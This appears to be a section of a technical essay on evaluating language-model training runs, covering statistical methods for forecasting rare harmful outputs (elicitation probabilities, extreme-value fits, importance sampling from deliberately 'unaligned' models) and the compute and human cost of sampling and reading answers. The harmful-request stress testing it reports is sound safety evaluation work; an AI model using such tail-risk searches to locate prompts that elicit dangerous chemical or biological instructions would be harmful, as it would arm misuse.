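### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

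A prompt with a good answer in the log may still have a small chance of producing a bad one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random answers per request, a judge model found at least one harmful answer for 74% of them. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. But it found a harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B for only 17.9% of requests, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's result unless the judge errs more often on Llama's answers.

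In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures that have not yet occurred. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they measure how quickly the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

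First they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log( −log p )

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. If one prompt in n has a score of at least ψ, then

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line.

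Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by 1.5. If the pattern continues, −log p is 6.1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The developer can therefore expect 100,000 prompts to include one that fails about once in 60 tries, even if she saw no failures among the first 1,000.

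Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the highest among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

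A factor of ten is a wide margin, but 900 clean answers alone would provide no such forecast. The line is also based on only ten prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' prompts differ from those in the evaluation. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which requires only teacher forcing but misses every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

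Importance sampling estimates the failure rate on a given prompt directly. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal state to make it less safe, sample from this altered model and correct for the change:

estimated rate = average of [ harmful (1 or 0) × P_original(answer) / P_altered(answer) ]

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times more likely under that model than under the original. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 0.01%. A plain sample of 500 would have a 5% chance of including at least one such answer. Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to produce matching estimates.

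The correction can fail if the altered model rarely writes some of the harmful answers that the original would write. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes very unstable, even though the altered model produces plenty of failures. Searching for prompts that trigger a failure has a similar weakness. It often finds none for the rarest outputs and so returns an estimate of zero, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and devote more of their computation to unfinished answers that seem headed toward a failure.

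Like automatic counters, all of these methods work only for failures that somebody has already defined. To find other failures, the developer still has to read answers, and reading 64 of them will probably reveal only problems that affect at least a few percent of answers.

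## What generation costs at evaluation time

The fifth premise is that samples are worth the time they take. On similar hardware, generating 64 answers can take a few seconds or several minutes, depending mainly on how far the hardware has to move the model's weights for each new token. Reading the answers usually takes longer than generating them.

### One pass per answer or one per token

*From Understanding to Generation* (2025) notes that scoring an existing answer takes a single forward pass through the network. Generating an answer takes one pass per token, so a 512-token answer needs 512 passes, one after another.

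In every pass, the GPU (the processor that runs the model) reads all the model's weights from memory. When it generates only one answer at a time, it does little arithmetic with each weight and spends most of its time waiting for memory.

Two techniques reduce this waste. A key-value cache stores the network's intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each pass processes only the newest one. Batching generates many answers at once, so they share each reading of the weights. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse. The answers can't share a cache, because each has its own earlier tokens.

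*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) gives a lower bound on the time for one step. For a batch of B answers, it is

time per step ≥ the larger of (W + K) / M and 2NB / F

Here W is the size of the weights in bytes, K the total size of the caches, M the number of bytes the GPU can read per second, N the number of parameters, and F the number of arithmetic operations the GPU can do per second.

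A model with 7 billion parameters in 16-bit precision (two bytes each) has 14 GB of weights. *PAPI* (2025) lists a memory speed of 1,935 GB per second and 312 trillion operations per second for the A100, a common data-centre GPU. Each generation step reads all the weights and produces one token per answer. At roughly 2 TB per second, a step therefore takes at least 7 ms, and 512 tokens take at least 3.6 seconds. This minimum is the same whether the GPU generates one answer or 150 at once, because arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights only above about 156 answers.

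This bound assumes that the model fits on one GPU, that the memory runs at full speed and that prompts and caches add no time. Caches matter in a large batch, though. If the model has 32 layers, each with 32 key-value heads of 128 numbers, the cache grows by about half a megabyte per token. By the last token, the cache for 64 answers takes up 17 GB, more than the weights. Counting the cache raises the bound for this batch from 3.6 to 5.8 seconds. Memory also limits batch size. *PipeMax* (2026) calculates that 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens would need about 133 GB of cache in Qwen3-32B, more than one GPU can hold.

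At the same speeds, scoring a single 512-token answer takes about 23 ms, and generating one takes over 150 times as long. Scoring a full batch of 64 preference pairs, with two answers each, takes 2.9 seconds, and generating 64 answers takes only about twice as long. Generation takes little time when the whole model fits on one GPU.

### Weights spread over several GPUs

Training takes much more memory than generation because it also requires storing gradients and optimizer state. Developers therefore often split the weights across GPUs, which is called sharding. In fully sharded data parallel (FSDP) training, each GPU stores one part of the model and gathers the rest from the other GPUs when needed. According to PyTorch's documentation, this gathering happens in every forward pass.

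During training, the GPUs gather the weights once for a pass over thousands of tokens, but during generation they have to gather them again for every token they add to each answer. If they receive data at 25 GB per second, gathering 14 GB of weights takes 0.56 seconds. Doing this for 512 tokens takes about 287 seconds, 80 times as long as reading the weights from local memory for each token.

A speed of 25 GB per second corresponds to a 200-gigabit network link, such as the one between three small machines in the forum post *FSDP Training on DGX Spark GB10 UMA*. GPUs inside one machine often have faster links. Each GPU also already holds its share of the weights, so with eight GPUs the time falls to about 251 seconds. But real networks rarely reach their full speed.

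This explains why the DPO reference code warns that sampling may be very slow with its FSDP trainer and advises turning it off. The code gives the same advice for its tensor-parallel trainer, which it describes as slower still, but the calculation doesn't apply there because tensor parallelism leaves the weights in place and sends intermediate results between GPUs at every layer. Specialised generation software routinely uses tensor parallelism, so it need not be slow. The cause may be this particular implementation, which its developers call experimental.

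Answers of different lengths can also stall generation. Every GPU has to take part in each gathering, so if one finishes its answers and stops, the others wait for it indefinitely. *Default `synced_gpus` to `True` when using `FullyShardedDataParallel`*, a change to the transformers library, prevents this by keeping every GPU running until the longest answer ends.

How much the delay matters depends on the length of the run. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training two models to reason in Cantonese. DPO on the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, took 3 hours and 33 minutes on four GPUs. Suppose a run of that length has eight evaluations, and at each one both the policy and the reference model generate a batch of answers. By the simpler bound, sampling would take about a minute if the weights were in place and 77 minutes if they had to be gathered for every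 token. The 77 minutes would make the run about a third longer, and a developer could reasonably refuse that for a sample log.

### Faster sampling and its drawbacks

The most direct remedy is to gather the weights once, generate all the answers and then release the copy. Gathering takes 0.56 seconds and generating takes 3.6. But each GPU needs enough memory to hold the whole model, which a developer who sharded it to save memory may not have.

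Sampling during training can also cause faults that the log would not show. In the forum thread *Doing inference with FSDP during training affects checkpointing*, a developer trained a 7-billion-parameter model to memorise "Two times 10 equals 20." and sampled from it during training by gathering the sharded weights. The samples were correct, but the saved model wrote mostly blanks. The saved model worked when the developer removed either the sampling step or the sharding. A second user reproduced the fault but found no cause. The software dates from 2024, and later versions may behave differently. Still, a developer who samples this way should load the saved model once and check that its answers match the samples.

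Another remedy is to pass the weights to an inference engine, such as the popular vLLM, which is software built only for generation. According to vLLM's documentation, it runs on its own GPUs in server mode and shares memory with the model being trained in colocate mode. Hugging Face's *No GPU left behind* (2025) reports that the company's training library supported only server mode until version 0.18.0. For a developer who samples eight times in a run, dedicated GPUs would sit idle almost all the time.

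Sharing GPUs avoids the idle time but leaves little memory to spare. *NgramRL* (2026) describes the policy, its gradients, the optimizer state and the key-value cache as competing for the same memory during reinforcement learning. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs failed after two steps because the GPUs ran out of memory while waking the engine. In an earlier run with the 8B model, waking the engine and copying in the new weights took about ten seconds per step, longer than the bound for writing 64 answers. The engine's speed therefore helps less when sampling is rare and brief. Compatibility can also be a problem, since Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration* lists only vLLM versions 0.16.0 to 0.24.0 as supported.

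The engine and the training program may also give slightly different results for the same model, because they do the same calculation in a different order and rounding errors differ. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two on identical Qwen3-8B weights. The engine began one answer with "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but the training program's most likely token after "states" was a colon followed by line breaks. Such differences can ruin a reinforcement learning run. When a larger model was trained on answers from vLLM, its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while with an engine that matched the training program exactly, it reached 0.753.

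Samples don't feed back into training in ordinary DPO, so the mismatch can affect only the log. It may even help there if the finished product will run on the same engine. Calculations that mix the two programs are the risk, such as an implicit reward that takes the policy's log-probability from the engine and the reference model's from the trainer. Both numbers should come from the same program. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that turning saved text back into tokens can produce a different sequence from the one the model generated, so a log that may be rescored should include the original tokens.

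Developers can avoid interrupting training by saving the model and sampling from the saved version on other machines. Fireworks AI's *dpo example* does this by loading the saved weights onto a separate deployment and collecting answers to evaluation prompts there. The samples come from the file that the developer might release, so a fault in saving would show up in them. This approach requires extra machines and about 14 GB of storage for every saved version of a 7B model, and it adds a delay during which a failing run continues.

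### Fewer prompts, shorter answers, rarer evaluations

Some settings of Hugging Face's logging callback save more time than others. In the example with 64 answers, halving the number of prompts lowers the bound only from 5.8 to 4.7 seconds, because the GPU still has to read all the weights 512 times. Halving the answer length lowers it to 2.3 seconds. Cutting prompts saves much more when there are too many for one batch. With eight GPUs that gather the weights for every token, a held-out set of 2,000 prompts would need four rounds, or about 17 minutes per evaluation.

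A few long answers often take up most of the generation time. In one measurement with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99% of answers finished within 30 seconds, while the last took about 123. Stopping at 30 seconds would have saved three quarters of the wait, but would also have cut off the answers most likely to contain a loop.

Loops can make a broken model take the most compute to sample. After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model of Cheng and colleagues often reached the right answer early, then kept writing doubts about it until it hit the limit of 16,384 tokens. This happened in 24.9% of its 31,126 benchmark answers, which must account for more than 90% of the 133 million tokens it wrote. A sudden rise in generation time is therefore a useful warning, and a program can record it with no extra work. A developer who sets a low limit to save time loses this warning,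 though the stop reasons will still show that many answers reached the limit.

Evaluating less often saves generation and reading time in proportion, but a failure that starts just after one evaluation goes unnoticed until the next. Storing the reference model's answers is the easiest way to save time. In the run with eight evaluations, it reduces the number of batches from 16 to nine and cuts the 77 minutes to 43. The stored answers are valid only for the same prompts and decoding settings. With random decoding, an unrepresentative answer would also be reused for comparison throughout the run, so storing several per prompt is worthwhile.

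### Reinforcement learning already has the samples

Reinforcement learning needs samples, and generating them usually takes most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) cites earlier measurements of 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for a training step. In the paper's own tests, generation took 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with long reasoning.

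Answer length seems to explain much of the range. In the first stage of Cheng and colleagues' reinforcement learning, on school arithmetic with a limit of 4,096 tokens, generation took 37% of the time for the 8B model and 23% for the 30B model. In the second stage, with four times that limit, it took 81% and 87%.

Because generation takes so much compute here, engineers have worked hard to speed it up. One method is speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes a few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, just as it would score an existing text. A rejection rule ensures that the output follows the main model's own probabilities. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding this method to vLLM made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast during the training of 8B models.

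The whole training step became only 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast, because speculation doesn't speed up the rest of it. If generation takes a share R of the step and becomes s times as fast, the step becomes

1 / ( R/s + 1 − R )

times as fast. With R = 66% and s = 1.77, that is about 1.4. The method can also backfire. When Iso and colleagues proposed tokens by matching earlier text instead of using a small model, generation took 1.4 to 2 times as long as without speculation.

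Developers normally discard the answers after each round of updates, according to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026). Saving them would be enough to keep a sample log. The second stage for Cheng and colleagues' 30B model had 300 steps, each with 192 answers averaging about 3,700 tokens. At roughly four bytes of text per token, all 57,600 answers would fit in less than a gigabyte. The run used 1,223 GPU-hours.

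Answers generated during training respond to training prompts under training settings, so they may not resemble what users will see. But adding a few held-out prompts requires little extra generation. In the first stage, Cheng and colleagues generated 64 validation answers every 25 steps, which added 2% to the 3,200 training answers generated over the same period.

The fifth premise therefore differs between the two routes. In reinforcement learning, samples take almost no extra time to obtain, and the only real work is reading them. In DPO, generating them takes extra time, though only a little if the developer avoids gathering the weights for every token.

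### Benchmarks cost more than a sample log

Generation takes a lot of compute when the purpose is to calculate a precise score. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) reports 960 GPU-hours to train a 7B model, 16 to evaluate it once on one set of programming problems, and 32 to evaluate it once on another, with 16 or 32 answers per problem. Ten such evaluations on both sets would take half as many GPU-hours as the training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that evaluation takes up a growing share of the compute used after pretraining for Ai2's Olmo models, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

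Some researchers try to avoid generation by training a small predictor, called a probe, to estimate benchmark results. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a full evaluation of a base model took 0.78 hours, while a probe took 0.05 hours. The probe was 61 times as fast as full evaluation for models that follow instructions and 232 times as fast for models that reason before answering. A probe needs its own training data. It is a good substitute for frequent benchmarking, but it can't replace a sample log because it returns only an estimated score, with no text to read.

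### The cost of reading

An answer of 512 tokens has about 380 words. At 240 words a minute, reading 64 such answers once takes about 1.7 hours, which costs $85 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. Checking them takes longer. At the pace of the readers in Wen and colleagues' study, 64 arguments about a long passage take 3.2 hours to check, and 64 programs take almost ten.

Model graders are much cheaper. *DiffScore* (2026) puts the cost of one GPT-4 grading method at $0.03 to $0.06 per text for 20 judgements, or $2 to $4 for 64 answers. GPT-4 is an old model, and a single judgement by a newer one may cost far less, but grading thousands of long answers at every evaluation can still be expensive.

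The table compares these amounts with the computing cost of some training runs, using the $2 per GPU-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes. Cheng and colleagues ran the DPO runs and the failed attempts.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 64 answers, weights in place | Four GPUs for 5.8 seconds | $0.01 |
| Writing 64 answers, weights gathered for every token | Four GPUs for 287 seconds | $0.64 |
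| Grading 64 answers with GPT-4 | 20 judgements each | $2–4 |
| Reading 64 answers once | 1.7 hours | $85 |
| Checking 64 answers against a passage | 3.2 hours | $160 |
| DPO run, 8B model | 14 GPU-hours | $28 |
| DPO run, 30B model | 115 GPU-hours | $230 |
| Three failed reinforcement-learning attempts, 30B model | about 775 GPU-hours | $1,550 |
| Final 21 days of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 112,896 GPU-hours | $226,000 |

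For the smallest run, reading 64 answers once costs more than retraining the model from scratch. For the largest, it costs about as much as 11 minutes of training.

### How often to look

A simple model shows how often sampling pays for itself. Suppose a run costs C, it fails with probability q at a random moment, and the failure is visible in every later sample. With n evenly spaced evaluations at a cost of c each, the failed run continues for half an interval on average before somebody stops it. The expected cost of evaluations and wasted training is

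n × c + q × C / (2n)

which is lowest when n = √( qC / (2c) ).

With q at 25%, the best number of evaluations for the 8B DPO run is about 16 if the samples go only to automatic counters and the weights are in place. It falls to two if generation gathers the weights for every token. If a person reads 64 answers at each evaluation, it falls below one, so it is best not to read any during the run. For the last 21 days of Olmo 3.1's training, where the samples already exist, the best number for the same reader is about 18, or slightly less than one a day.

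The model leaves out the cost of building on a flawed result. After the $28 DPO run, Cheng and colleagues spent 441 GPU-hours, or $882, on reinforcement learning that started from its output. If they had found a serious flaw from DPO only after that, they would have had to pay for both stages again. Reading 64 answers between the stages pays for itself if it has at least a 10% chance of catching such a flaw. Reading 20 answers, which costs about $27, pays for itself if the chance is at least 3%.

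Cheng and colleagues judged the DPO stage by what the models wrote, because the training curves of both runs looked successful. The 8B model reached 98.5% reward accuracy on held-out pairs only 14% of the way through its run. After each run, they read the model's answers to eight fixed prompts. The smaller model had resumed writing out its reasoning, as they had hoped, but it also began a translation with a polite introduction even though the prompt had asked for no explanation.

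A benchmark then showed how serious such chattiness could be. Its prompts asked for a single letter, and the share of the larger model's answers that complied fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after it. Cheng and colleagues traced this to their rule that the chosen answer in each pair had to be longer than the rejected one. Eight answers had been enough to hint at the problem, but reading them during the 3.5-hour run would have saved very little.

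The failed attempts make reading samples look less useful. In the first, the validation reward rose to 0.492, higher than in any later run, but entropy fell by 82%, and a chart of entropy revealed the problem. Another attempt ran out of memory. Reading samples would therefore have saved only part of the $1,550, and perhaps none.
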